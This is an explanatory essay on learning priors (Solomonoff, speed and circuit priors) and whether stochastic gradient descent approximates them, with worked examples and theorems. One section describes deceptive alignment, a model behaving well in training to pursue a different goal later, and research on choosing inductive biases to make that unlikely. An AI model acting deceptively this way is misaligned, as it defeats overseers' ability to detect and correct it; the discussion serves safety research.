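# Solomonoff, speed and circuit priors, and whether stochastic gradient descent approximates them

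## Why learning from data needs a prior

A machine learning method takes a finite set of inputs with their correct outputs and returns a function that also covers other inputs. Many functions fit any such set but disagree on other inputs, so the method needs some basis besides fit to the data for choosing among them. In Bayesian statistics, that basis is a *prior*, a weighting of the candidate hypotheses that the statistician fixes before seeing any data.

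Theoretical computer science has produced several very general priors. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, favours functions that a short program can compute. Speed priors favour fast programs, and circuit priors favour computations that need few logic gates. People usually train neural networks without writing down any prior, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts numerical weights little by little. Some researchers nevertheless hold that a trained network behaves much like a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. If they are right, one can ask whether the prior behind that posterior resembles any of these three, or whether engineers could make it do so.

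### What 64 labels leave open

A Boolean function of seven bits takes a string of seven zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. There are 2⁷ = 128 such strings, and a function can return either value on each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If a learner sees the correct output, or label, for 64 of the inputs, a function that gets those right can still return either value on each of the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data, about 2 × 10¹⁹. Further labels reduce this number, but even with 127 labels known, two functions still fit, and they disagree on the remaining input.

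For any unlabelled input, half of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the labels return 0 and half return 1, so a learner that treats them all alike predicts at even odds every time. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested such a learner in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. It chose uniformly at random among the functions that fit 64 labels, and it did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Ten-layer neural networks trained on the same kind of data did better when the target function had a simple description, but they also did poorly on very complex targets.

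The *no free lunch* theorems for supervised learning state that all learners reach the same average accuracy if every possible target gets equal weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) points out that real problems disproportionately generate data of low complexity, meaning data that a short description can reproduce, whereas nearly every data set in a uniform sample has high complexity. For example, there are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of 100 bits or less. In any fixed description language, then, fewer than one in 130 million of these functions has a description that short. Since functions with little pattern dominate the average over all targets, a learner's poor performance on them may not matter in practice.

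### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference makes the learner's preference explicit. Write *f* for a function and *S* for the training set, the examples with their labels. The prior P(f) is the probability that the learner gives to *f* before seeing *S*. The *likelihood* P(S|f) is the probability of the observed labels if *f* is the true function. When the labels contain no errors the likelihood has only two values, 1 if *f* matches every label in *S* and 0 if it misses any. The *posterior* P(f|S) is the probability of *f* after the learner has taken the data into account, and Bayes' rule gives it as

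P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit.

The seven-bit inputs also give an example small enough to work by hand. The training set is the 64 inputs whose first two bits are equal, and each is labelled with its first bit. The learner considers only three hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
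|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return the first bit | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Return 1 only if the first two bits are both 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The constant function starts with the most weight and loses all of it, because half of the training inputs carry the label 0. The other two both fit. Their products add up to P(S) = 1/2, and division by 1/2 gives the last column. The learner can now predict. On the input 1000000 the two surviving hypotheses disagree, and the probability of a 1 is 2/3. On 0100000 both return 0, so the learner is certain, although it has never seen an input of that kind. (The certainty is an artefact of having let only three hypotheses into the prior.)

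The odds between the two remaining hypotheses were two to one before the data came in and are still two to one afterwards. The 64 labels eliminate hypotheses but don't change the relative odds of those that remain, however many there are. As Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) note in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, P(S) is constant for a given training set, so every difference in posterior probability among functions that fit comes from the prior.

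*Inductive bias* is a broader notion than a prior, covering whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias is explicit in its prior, but a method can have an inductive bias without using probabilities. For example, a rule that gives each new input the label of the most similar known input prefers functions whose output seldom changes between neighbours, even if its designer never thought of that as a preference.

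### Functions, programs, circuits and weights

Discussions of simplicity in neural networks often conflate four different objects. A *function*, as used so far, is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. For seven-bit inputs, it is a table of 128 entries, and the table does not show how to compute the outputs.

A *program* is a text in some programming language that computes a function step by step, and it has a length and a running time. For example, the parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. One program for it goes through the bits and flips a stored value at each 1. Another stores all 128 answers and looks up the right one, which makes it much longer but possibly faster. A third works like the first but wastes a million steps before answering. Since one can always add an instruction that does nothing, any function that has a program has infinitely many.

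A *circuit* is a loop-free network of gates, each of which performs one elementary operation on its inputs. Six gates can compute the parity of seven bits if each returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. These gates need six sequential steps if arranged in a chain, but only three if arranged in a tree that processes pairs of bits at the same time. Circuits of the same size that compute the same function can therefore differ in serial running time, so penalizing size is different from penalizing serial running time.

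*Weights* are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a setting of the weights determines a function. Mingard and colleagues call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. It is heavily many-to-one. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 40 units, the size used in the seven-bit experiments, allows up to 40! such rearrangements, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, which is more than the number of seven-bit Boolean functions. The experimenters also round the network's final output to 0 or 1, so a slight change to the weights usually doesn't change the function. Each function that the network can compute robustly therefore occupies a region of the space of weights, and some regions are vastly larger than others.

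The Solomonoff and speed priors penalize programs, the circuit prior penalizes circuits, and SGD works on weights. To compare them, we have to convert each to a distribution over functions by adding up the probabilities of all the programs, circuits or weight settings that compute the same function. A claim that networks "prefer simple solutions" is hard to assess unless it is clear whether "simple" describes programs, circuits, weight settings or functions.

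### Stochastic gradient descent and its unwritten preference

Training begins with random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A *loss* function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The step then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches. After enough steps, a large network typically matches every training label. Researchers who study inductive bias often stop there, record which function the network computes on inputs outside the training set, and start again from new random weights.

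The loss depends only on the training examples. If two functions match every label, the error count on the training set can't distinguish them, yet SGD has to end on one or the other. It does not end on all of the 2⁶⁴ candidates equally often, or it would predict no better than the uniform learner. The network can also reach bad functions. Mingard and colleagues recall a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in a standard image collection. SGD still found weights that matched every label, with moderately more computation. Networks can therefore memorise, but when the labels are correct they mostly learn something better, so training must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

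The prior could enter SGD training in two places. The architecture and random starting weights make some functions far more likely than others before training begins. The steps of SGD may then add their own bias, since they follow the local slope and reach some solutions more readily than others. Logistic regression, which separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, shows this second effect clearly. If any boundary separates the classes perfectly, infinitely many do. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent nonetheless approaches the one with the widest margin to the nearest points, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require a wide margin. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues set out to measure whether the starting weights or the steps matter more in deep networks.

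A preference of this kind shows when two features of the data always occur together. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, then given the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, as the two surviving hypotheses did in the table above. Hubinger reports that the trained model always sorts by colour. The example comes from a talk and he gives no numbers for it, but the argument does not depend on which feature the model uses.

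### Deceptive models and the question of 2022

The same logic underlies a worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A *deceptive model* behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. It need not make mistakes or tell falsehoods during training. Hubinger stresses that its behaviour in training is indistinguishable from that of a model with the intended goal, so which of the two training produces depends on inductive bias, not on the training data.

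Alignment researchers therefore wanted a prior that would make deceptive models improbable. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) described the general strategy as structuring a learning algorithm's inductive biases so that aligned models become far likelier than misaligned ones. *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (Christiano, 2018) had suggested a reason to hope that favoring small circuits would help, since a circuit that works out that it should predict well, and then does so, ought to be larger than one that just predicts.

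A prior can protect against harm only if training can be made to follow it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) stated this problem in the form that later discussion has mostly kept. Suppose that SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler, so that the probability of training ending on a given function is roughly that function's posterior probability. In the example with three hypotheses, about two runs in three would then end on "return the first bit" and one in three on the rival that also fits. A developer who disliked those odds could change the prior, for instance through the architecture or the distribution of the starting weights, and expect the odds to change accordingly. Hebbar and Hubinger thought that, under this assumption, it might be possible to approximate certain combinations of the Solomonoff, speed and circuit priors.

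But training may instead be strongly *path-dependent*, meaning that the final model's behaviour depends heavily on the details and order of training. Training may then rarely find a solution even if it has a high prior probability. There may be no sequence of small improvements that leads to the solution, or the sequence may be so slow that the network learns other features first, which reduce the loss and leave little gradient for learning the slower ones. Hebbar and Hubinger concluded that the three priors should be almost impossible to construct in this case, because solutions differ so widely in how easily training can find them. They remained mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low. In his talk of the same year, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both quite plausible.

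Even if stochastic gradient descent were a faithful Bayesian sampler, that would not by itself show that it approximates a Solomonoff, speed or circuit prior. It would sample from the posterior of whatever prior it has, and for an ordinary network that prior is induced by the architecture and starting weights. Such a network also performs the same number of arithmetic operations whatever its weights are, so neither running time nor the number of gates distinguishes one setting of the weights from another unless someone first explains how to find a smaller or faster computation inside the fixed one.

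## The Solomonoff prior: a penalty on program length

The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Solomonoff devised it in 1964 for predicting sequences, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous around 1970. The learner sees a binary string one bit at a time and assigns a probability to the next bit. This setting also covers functions, since the truth table of a Boolean function with seven input bits is a string of 128 bits.

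### From coin flips to a prior

The definition needs a particular kind of computer, the *monotone Turing machine*. It reads its program from an input tape, computes on a second tape and writes its results on a third. It can only move forward along the input and output tapes, so it can't change a bit it has written. Every cell of the input tape holds a 0 or a 1, with no blank to mark the end of a program. A monotone machine U is *universal* if it can imitate every other monotone machine T. When the input begins with the code for T, U writes whatever T would write if given the rest of the tape.

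Since no blank follows it, a program has to be *self-delimiting*, meaning that its own bits show where it ends. A simple self-delimiting code for positive whole numbers writes the number in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. The number 5 is 101 in binary and becomes 00101, where the two zeros show that two more digits follow the leading 1. In a self-delimiting code, no codeword is the beginning of another.

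This property keeps the total weight finite. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Suppose we fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin. The tape begins with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is the program's weight. It cannot begin with two different self-delimiting programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

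Let x be the string observed so far. A program for x consists of the bits that U has read at the moment when it writes the last bit of x, and U may go on to print more. The Solomonoff prior of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. As Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, explain, no program in this sum is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality applies. M(x) is also the probability that U's output begins with x when the input tape holds coin flips. To predict, the learner divides: the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

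Suppose that the learner has seen eight 1s and that only five programs begin their output that way. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.)

| Program | Length in bits | Weight in units of 1/4096 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1s for ever | 6 | 64 | 1 |
| The same, with a useless instruction | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Print eight 1s, then 0s for ever | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Print eight 1s, then run on without printing | 11 | 2 | none |
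| "Copy the rest of the tape" (4 bits), then eight 1s | 12 | 1 | 0 or 1 at even odds |

The total is 87 units. Programs that continue with a 1 account for 64 + 16 + ½ = 80.5, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 80.5/87, or about 92.5%. For a 0 it is 4.5/87, or about 5.2%. The remaining 2.3% belongs to the program that prints nothing more. Because of such programs, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, so M is, strictly speaking, a *semimeasure* and not a probability measure. If the ninth bit is a 1, the third and fourth programs drop out and the copying program keeps half its weight.

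### Four theorems

*Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. The *invariance theorem* states that a change of machine shifts K by at most a constant. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. If V has a short program for x, U can print x by putting the interpreter in front of that program. This adds only the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x.

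*Dominance* concerns rival predictors. Take any prior μ over sequences that some machine T can compute, and let ⟨T⟩ be the code for T on U. Then for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)) μ(x).

A fraction 2^(−ℓ(⟨T⟩)) of all coin-flip tapes begin with ⟨T⟩, and on those tapes U does exactly what T does. The sum that defines M therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every computable prior.

Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than a rival. A common measure of error is *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Summed over a string, log loss equals −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. If the code for a rival has 1,000 bits, M's total log loss can exceed the rival's by at most 1,000 bits, even over a billion predictions. Troiani and Murfet extended this to statistical models with continuous parameters.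 They built one machine that draws parameter values from a model's prior in ever finer steps and uses them to sample data. The probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's *evidence*, the average probability of the data over the model's prior. By dominance, M gives the data at least this evidence divided by a constant that does not grow with the amount of data.

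Solomonoff's *error bound*, which he published in 1978, adds the assumption that a computable random process μ generates the data. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. By dominance, M's expected total log loss exceeds that of μ itself by at most K(μ) bits. At each step the expected excess is a standard measure of the distance between the true and the predicted probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pinsker's inequality states that this divergence, in bits, is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Adding up over all steps gives

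Σ E[(M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where E is the average over the data that μ can generate and x runs through the successive histories. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the squared errors add up to less than 347 over an infinite future. The root-mean-square error can therefore exceed 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 steps. The bound leaves open which steps those are, and they could well come first.

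*Levin's coding theorem* relates the probability of a string to the length of its shortest program. Let m(x) be the total weight of all programs that print exactly x and stop. Then −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant. K(x) is at least −log₂ m(x) because the shortest program is itself a term in the sum. To show that K(x) exceeds −log₂ m(x) by at most a constant, a computer can run all programs in parallel and keep a rising estimate of m(x) for every x. Whenever the estimate for some x passes 2^(−k) for a whole number k, it reserves an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords reserved for x weigh less than m(x) in total, so by Kraft's inequality a codeword of the required length is always available. The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than −log₂ m(x), and adding a decoder of constant length turns it into a program for x.

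A string that many long programs print therefore also has a short program. If 2³⁰ programs of 100 bits print x, they have the same total weight as one program of 70 bits, and by the theorem x has a program of roughly that length. For the 128-bit tables, the theorem means that the Solomonoff prior of a Boolean function f is 2^(−K(f)) up to a constant factor. The match with the shortest program is looser for M, which also counts programs that go on printing, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that it does not hold even up to a constant.

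### Running time and the halting problem

Neither the weights nor K depends on how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. Consider again the program for parity that wastes a million steps before it answers. The instruction to wait costs only the few bits that it takes to write down "a million", and changing this to "a trillion" costs a few more. The lookup program needs well over a hundred bits, so it receives far less weight, however fast it runs. (An argument that the Solomonoff prior favours manipulative hypotheses starts from this indifference to computing costs.)

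Because running time is unlimited, no program can compute M exactly. Computing M(x) requires knowing, for each program, whether it will ever print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and then does the opposite of the answer, which would make the answer wrong.

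An exact value of M(x) would give us such a procedure. The procedure would run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. Once the total is within 2^(−n) of M(x), any program shorter than n bits that has not yet printed x never will, because its weight would push the total past M(x). We can rewrite any program to print x when it halts, so the procedure would also solve the halting problem.

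The same parallel run shows what *approximable from below* means. The running total never decreases and converges to M(x), so one can compute ever better lower bounds, but not how much weight is still missing. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate how long a program can run before it halts. Among Turing machines with only five internal states that eventually halt, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, researchers know of one that halts only after so many steps that the number of atoms in the universe is negligible by comparison.

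Predictions are harder still to approximate. A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and because the estimates of both parts rise, the estimated ratio can move either way. It converges on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg proves that no method can approach the predictions steadily from below.

A better definition could not have avoided the problem, because any method that learns every computable pattern must be incomputable. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigned a probability of at most one half. Its predictions therefore never converge on the correct bits, although a program that contains a copy of the predictor can generate the whole sequence.

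### The choice of machine

The best-known objection to the Solomonoff prior concerns the constant in the invariance theorem. The theorem guarantees that the constant is finite, but not that it is small. A designer could build a second universal machine, V, that prints eight 1s and then 0s forever if the first bit of the tape is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the tape as U would. V can therefore imitate every machine that U can, using one extra bit.

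With the data from the table, V makes a very different prediction from U. The rule "eight 1s, then 0s" has a one-bit program on V, with weight 1/2, or 2,048 units. The five old programs are each one bit longer than on U and have a total weight of 43.5 units. The predicted probability of a 0 is therefore about 98%, compared with about 5% on U. Nothing in the definition of universality makes U the better machine. V may seem rigged to someone used to U, and someone who had grown up programming V could object that U needs ten bits of code for an elementary operation.

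According to Sterkenburg, the difference in complexity per bit between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but if the string is fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. Learning from a finite data set is the second case. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the normalised weight of a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. Even a 100-bit interpreter therefore allows a factor of about 10⁶⁰. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitable machine, Solomonoff's prior can take almost any shape on strings of a given finite length.

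The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this defence is incompatible with the usual answer to the prior's incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. The convergence guarantee applies to the exact prior, and no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

Sterkenburg also questions what simplicity contributes. The bound on log loss follows from dominance alone. A Bayesian who gives a predictor prior weight w loses at most −log₂ w bits more than that predictor, whatever the reason for the weight, so assigning the weights by some other computable rule would give the same form of guarantee. In addition, for any computable learning method, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method an approximation to Solomonoff's. Calling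 a method approximately Solomonoff is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the machine. Sterkenburg raises the same difficulty for such claims about random neural networks.

Despite the objection, program length can still be a meaningful measure when the data set is large. Interpreters for the common programming languages are of moderate size, and a data set of a billion bits can easily outweigh them. But the seven-bit functions have tables of only 128 bits, so a constant of even 50 bits could reorder most of the hypotheses that matter. At that scale, the choice of machine determines much of the ranking that the choice of prior was supposed to determine.

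### Measuring length from what one already has

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that there is no absolute notion of simplicity. They instead measure the length of a program relative to an *information vantage point*, meaning everything already available to the learner. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which is long when written out and shorter as a compressed file. A one-line command retrieves it on a computer with internet access, and the title is enough for somebody who knows the play. The relevant length is the number of bits needed to identify the text from a given vantage point.

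Formally, the machine gets a second read-only tape, which holds the available information q. Consulting this tape adds nothing to a program's length except the bits needed to say what to look for. The prior M^q(x) is again the probability that a coin-flip program prints a string beginning with x, but now with access to q. If a better programming language is available, q contains its interpreter, so a program needs only a short pointer to the interpreter instead of a full copy. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, had suggested a related remedy, putting background knowledge before the data as if the learner had observed it first. With that older method, a learner given a long history of 0s becomes almost certain of another 0, whereas a learner that only has the history available in q still reserves some probability for a 1 when a new task begins.

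The main theorem compares M^q with any other predictor, whose code we can call p. Apart from a constant that depends only on the machine,

(log loss of M^q on x) − (log loss of p on x) ≤ I^q(p : x).

The right-hand side measures the information about the data x that p contains and q does not. It equals log₂(M^{p,q}(x)/M^q(x)), the number of bits M^q would save on x if it were also given p. A predictor with next year's football results written into its code can beat M^q by a wide margin. By a second theorem, if an r-bit program generates p from q and coin flips, then p contains on average at most r bits of additional information about x, up to a constant. If human ingenuity is a computable process that starts from q, engineers cannot build a predictor much better than M^q except by luck.

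This argument substantially answers one form of the objection, the worry that a rival with a better language will predict far better. Such a rival must either share the language, in which case it belongs in q, or have information that the learner lacks. The argument also partly avoids Neth's dilemma, since it holds for finite data and does not appeal to convergence.

However, it does not settle which continuation is more probable. The theorem still needs a reference machine to read q, and its constant depends on that machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on one that is accessible from physics and has short interpreters for common purposes. Suppose they agreed on V instead. Half of all coin-flip tapes begin with a 1 and make V behave exactly like U, so V gives every string at least half the probability that U does. V's total log loss therefore never exceeds U's by more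 than one bit, and every guarantee for U holds for V with one bit added. Yet after eight 1s the two machines gave opposite predictions, each with high probability. If the ninth bit is a 1, the total log loss is 5.67 bits on U and 6.67 on V. V's loss on the ninth bit is much larger than U's, but its loss on the first eight was less than one bit, against 5.56 on U.

A guarantee about total loss therefore cannot exclude V, even though V gave the ninth 1 a probability of only 2%. Excluding it requires arguing that V is an unnatural machine, and Sterkenburg had observed that arguments for a preferred machine look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias. The vantage point makes that bias easier to discuss, because one can ask what information a learner has, but some bias is still needed. Ebtekar and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that one cannot be sure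 that M^q will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better.

Their guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the learner must commit to a 0 or a 1 and is scored on its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" would get at least half of them right. The sequence is highly artificial, and the authors speculate that a weaker bound may hold for such losses, but they have not proved one.

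M^q is no more computable than M, but one can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and giving each n-bit program prefix a share 2^(−n) of the computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this approximation competes well with every predictor that is both short and fast, but that the running time it needs to do so grows exponentially with the predictor's length. For a predictor of only 100 bits, the running time is already multiplied by about 10³⁰.

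## Speed priors: a penalty on running time

The Solomonoff prior gives a program nearly the same weight whether it answers at once or idles for a trillion steps first. In 1973, Levin proposed a measure of complexity that does charge for time. A program's cost is its length plus the logarithm of its running time t(p, x), and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)], over all programs p that print x.

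On this measure, a million steps cost about 20 bits and a trillion steps about 40.

### Dividing computing time among programs

The logarithm comes from *Levin search*, a procedure for finding a string with an easily checked property when we don't know which program prints one. The search runs programs in phases, because if it ran them one after another, the first one that never halts would block the rest. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is its length in bits. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program runs for about a million steps and a 20-bit program runs for 1,024.

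A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t ≤ 2^(i−ℓ), or equivalently if ℓ + log₂ t ≤ i. So ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up, is the number of the phase in which the program first finishes. Unlike K, Kt can therefore be computed, at least to the nearest bit, by running the phases until x appears. It must eventually appear because some program contains x and prints it.

By Kraft's inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The search therefore completes a program of ℓ bits and t steps after at most 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps. The slowdown factor doesn't depend on how long the program runs, but for a 30-bit program it is about four billion. The search would be far slower if it shared time by a program's position in a list, as in a scheme that Schmidhuber (2000) considers in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. That scheme gives the first program every second step, the next program every second of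 the remaining steps, and so on. A ten-bit program in thousandth place would then run for one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, compared with about one in 2¹⁰ under Levin's division.

### Schmidhuber's original prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior, which he published separately in 2002. He began from a postulate about resources: the total prior probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of the search takes about twice as long as the one before, each should get half the probability. The *speed prior* is therefore

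S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) S_i(x), summed over the phases i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where S_i(x) is the total weight, 2^(−ℓ(p)) each, of the programs that print x within phase i. If S_i had no time limit, it would be the Solomonoff prior.

To see how much a single program contributes, suppose that it first finishes in phase i. It also finishes in every later phase, so its total contribution is 2^(−ℓ) × (2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + …), or 2 × 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ). Since i is ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up, this comes to

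2^(−2ℓ) / t,

give or take a factor of two. The length counts twice. A longer program is less likely to come up in coin flips, and it also receives a smaller share of the time in each phase. One extra bit of length costs as much as a fourfold increase in running time.

Schmidhuber had already used a similar search on neural networks. Each program, written in an assembler-like language, output the weights of a network, and the search looked for a program whose network classified a small set of examples correctly. He reports that on several toy problems these networks generalised far better than those produced by conventional learning algorithms. The search did not use gradient descent on the weights, so the results show that one can impose such a prior on a small network, but not that ordinary training does so.

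### What speed priors can predict

For over a decade nobody had proved how well Schmidhuber's prior predicts, except on data drawn from a prior like it. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, supplied the first general results. They also proposed a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

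Each program's weight is now 2 to the power of minus Levin's measure, which is the program's length ℓ plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The variant satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate because, if a string takes more than t steps to compute, each of its programs has a weight below 2^(−ℓ)/t, and by Kraft's inequality the weights of all such programs add up to at most 1/t. Slow programs also lose influence on both priors as the data accumulate. If one program prints the first n bits in n² steps, programs that need n³ steps eventually contribute a negligible share of the total.

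Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to generate the first n bits of a sequence. After a million bits it has run for 10¹² steps, so its weight under the variant is 2^(−100)/10¹², or about 2^(−140). The variant's total log loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with 100 for the Solomonoff prior. A learner that always guesses the more likely bit incurs at least one bit of log loss per mistake, so it makes at most 140 mistakes in a million predictions. Under Schmidhuber's original speed prior, the limit is about 240. Filan and colleagues proved that under either speed prior, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of n for any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n.

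The two priors differ on random data. Suppose that a random process μ generates the sequence and that a program can compute its probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. For any measure of loss between 0 and 1 per prediction, let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ. The variant's expected loss exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows no faster than log n. On n flips of a fair coin L is n/2, so the excess is at most of the order of √(n log n), which becomes negligible per prediction.

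The proof uses a coding method that gives a string x with probability μ(x) a program of about −log₂ μ(x) bits, plus a fixed decoder. The variant then gives x at least μ(x) divided by a power of n. Schmidhuber's original, which counts the program's length twice, is guaranteed to give x only μ(x)² divided by a power of n. For a thousand coin flips, the square is 2^(−2000) instead of 2^(−1000), so the guarantee allows an excess log loss of a thousand bits, one per flip, and is too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that the original has no bound like the variant's on random sequences, but they left the question open. Schmidhuber had a reason not to worry about this case, since *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) assumes that a deterministic computation produces all data, including data that looks random.

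### The time needed to compute them

Both priors are computable to any desired relative accuracy. An algorithm can run the phases of the search, add up the contributions to S(x) and stop when the remainder is small enough. For the original, the phases after the k-th can add at most 2^(−k), so 20 phases bring the remainder below one in a million. The variant converges much more slowly, since many long programs might each print x as soon as the machine has read them. The proof shows only that their total weight after k phases is at most about 1/k. Bringing this bound below one in a million takes on the order of a million phases, each twice as long as the last. In the worst case, the time to compute the original is exponential in the length of x, and the proven upper bound for the variant is doubly exponential.

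No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely. Putnam's construction would turn such a program into an easily computed sequence on which its every prediction is wrong, but a close approximation would make only logarithmically many mistakes on that sequence. The original prior can still be computed in polynomial time along any sequence that is easy to compute, while the proven time bound for the variant on such sequences is exponential. The original therefore takes less computation to use, but the variant has the better guarantee. A third option is to cut the calculation short. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a fixed-length version of the speed prior that a computer can evaluate completely.

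One could also exclude slow programs entirely. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that, for suitable limits on program length and running time, a single polynomial-time predictor can learn every process within those limits. Unlike with a speed prior, the user has to choose the limits in advance, and the predictor can fail on processes that need somewhat more time.

### One bit for each doubling

Both speed priors favor fast programs less strongly than their name suggests. They are better thought of as Solomonoff priors with a correction for time, because a program loses only one bit of weight each time its running time doubles. A billion steps lower a program's weight by about 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text at eight bits each. Under the variant, a program that takes a billion times as long as an instant one still gets more weight if it is 31 bits shorter. Under the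 original, it needs to be only 15 bits shorter.

The time penalty becomes severe when running time grows exponentially. Under the variant, a program that takes 2ⁿ steps to print n bits has a time penalty of n bits, about the same as the length penalty for a program that lists the n bits one by one. Even if the slow program is very short, it therefore has hardly any advantage over the list. Under the original, length counts twice, so the list's penalty is about 2n bits and a short but slow program keeps an advantage of about n bits. A program that takes n² steps has a time penalty of only 40 bits for a million bits of output under either definition.

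Modern physics is an awkward case for a speed prior. Hubinger (2022) points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that the equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a page, but quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know faster approximations, but there is no sign that nature uses them. Schmidhuber, by contrast, used his prior in 2000 to predict that the timing of radioactive beta decay, which physicists regard as random, follows a short and fast algorithm. He acknowledged that there was no evidence for this and suggested that nobody had looked systematically. Hubinger thinks that speed may matter more for things like brains, since evolution selects for energy efficiency and fast computations tend to use less energy.

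The rate of one bit per doubling of running time also depends on the machine. Some tasks take t steps on a Turing machine with several work tapes but about t² steps on a machine with one, and log₂ t² is twice log₂ t. Moving to the one-tape machine can therefore double the time penalty, while the length penalty changes by at most a constant. Schmidhuber specifies several work tapes to avoid such slowdowns.

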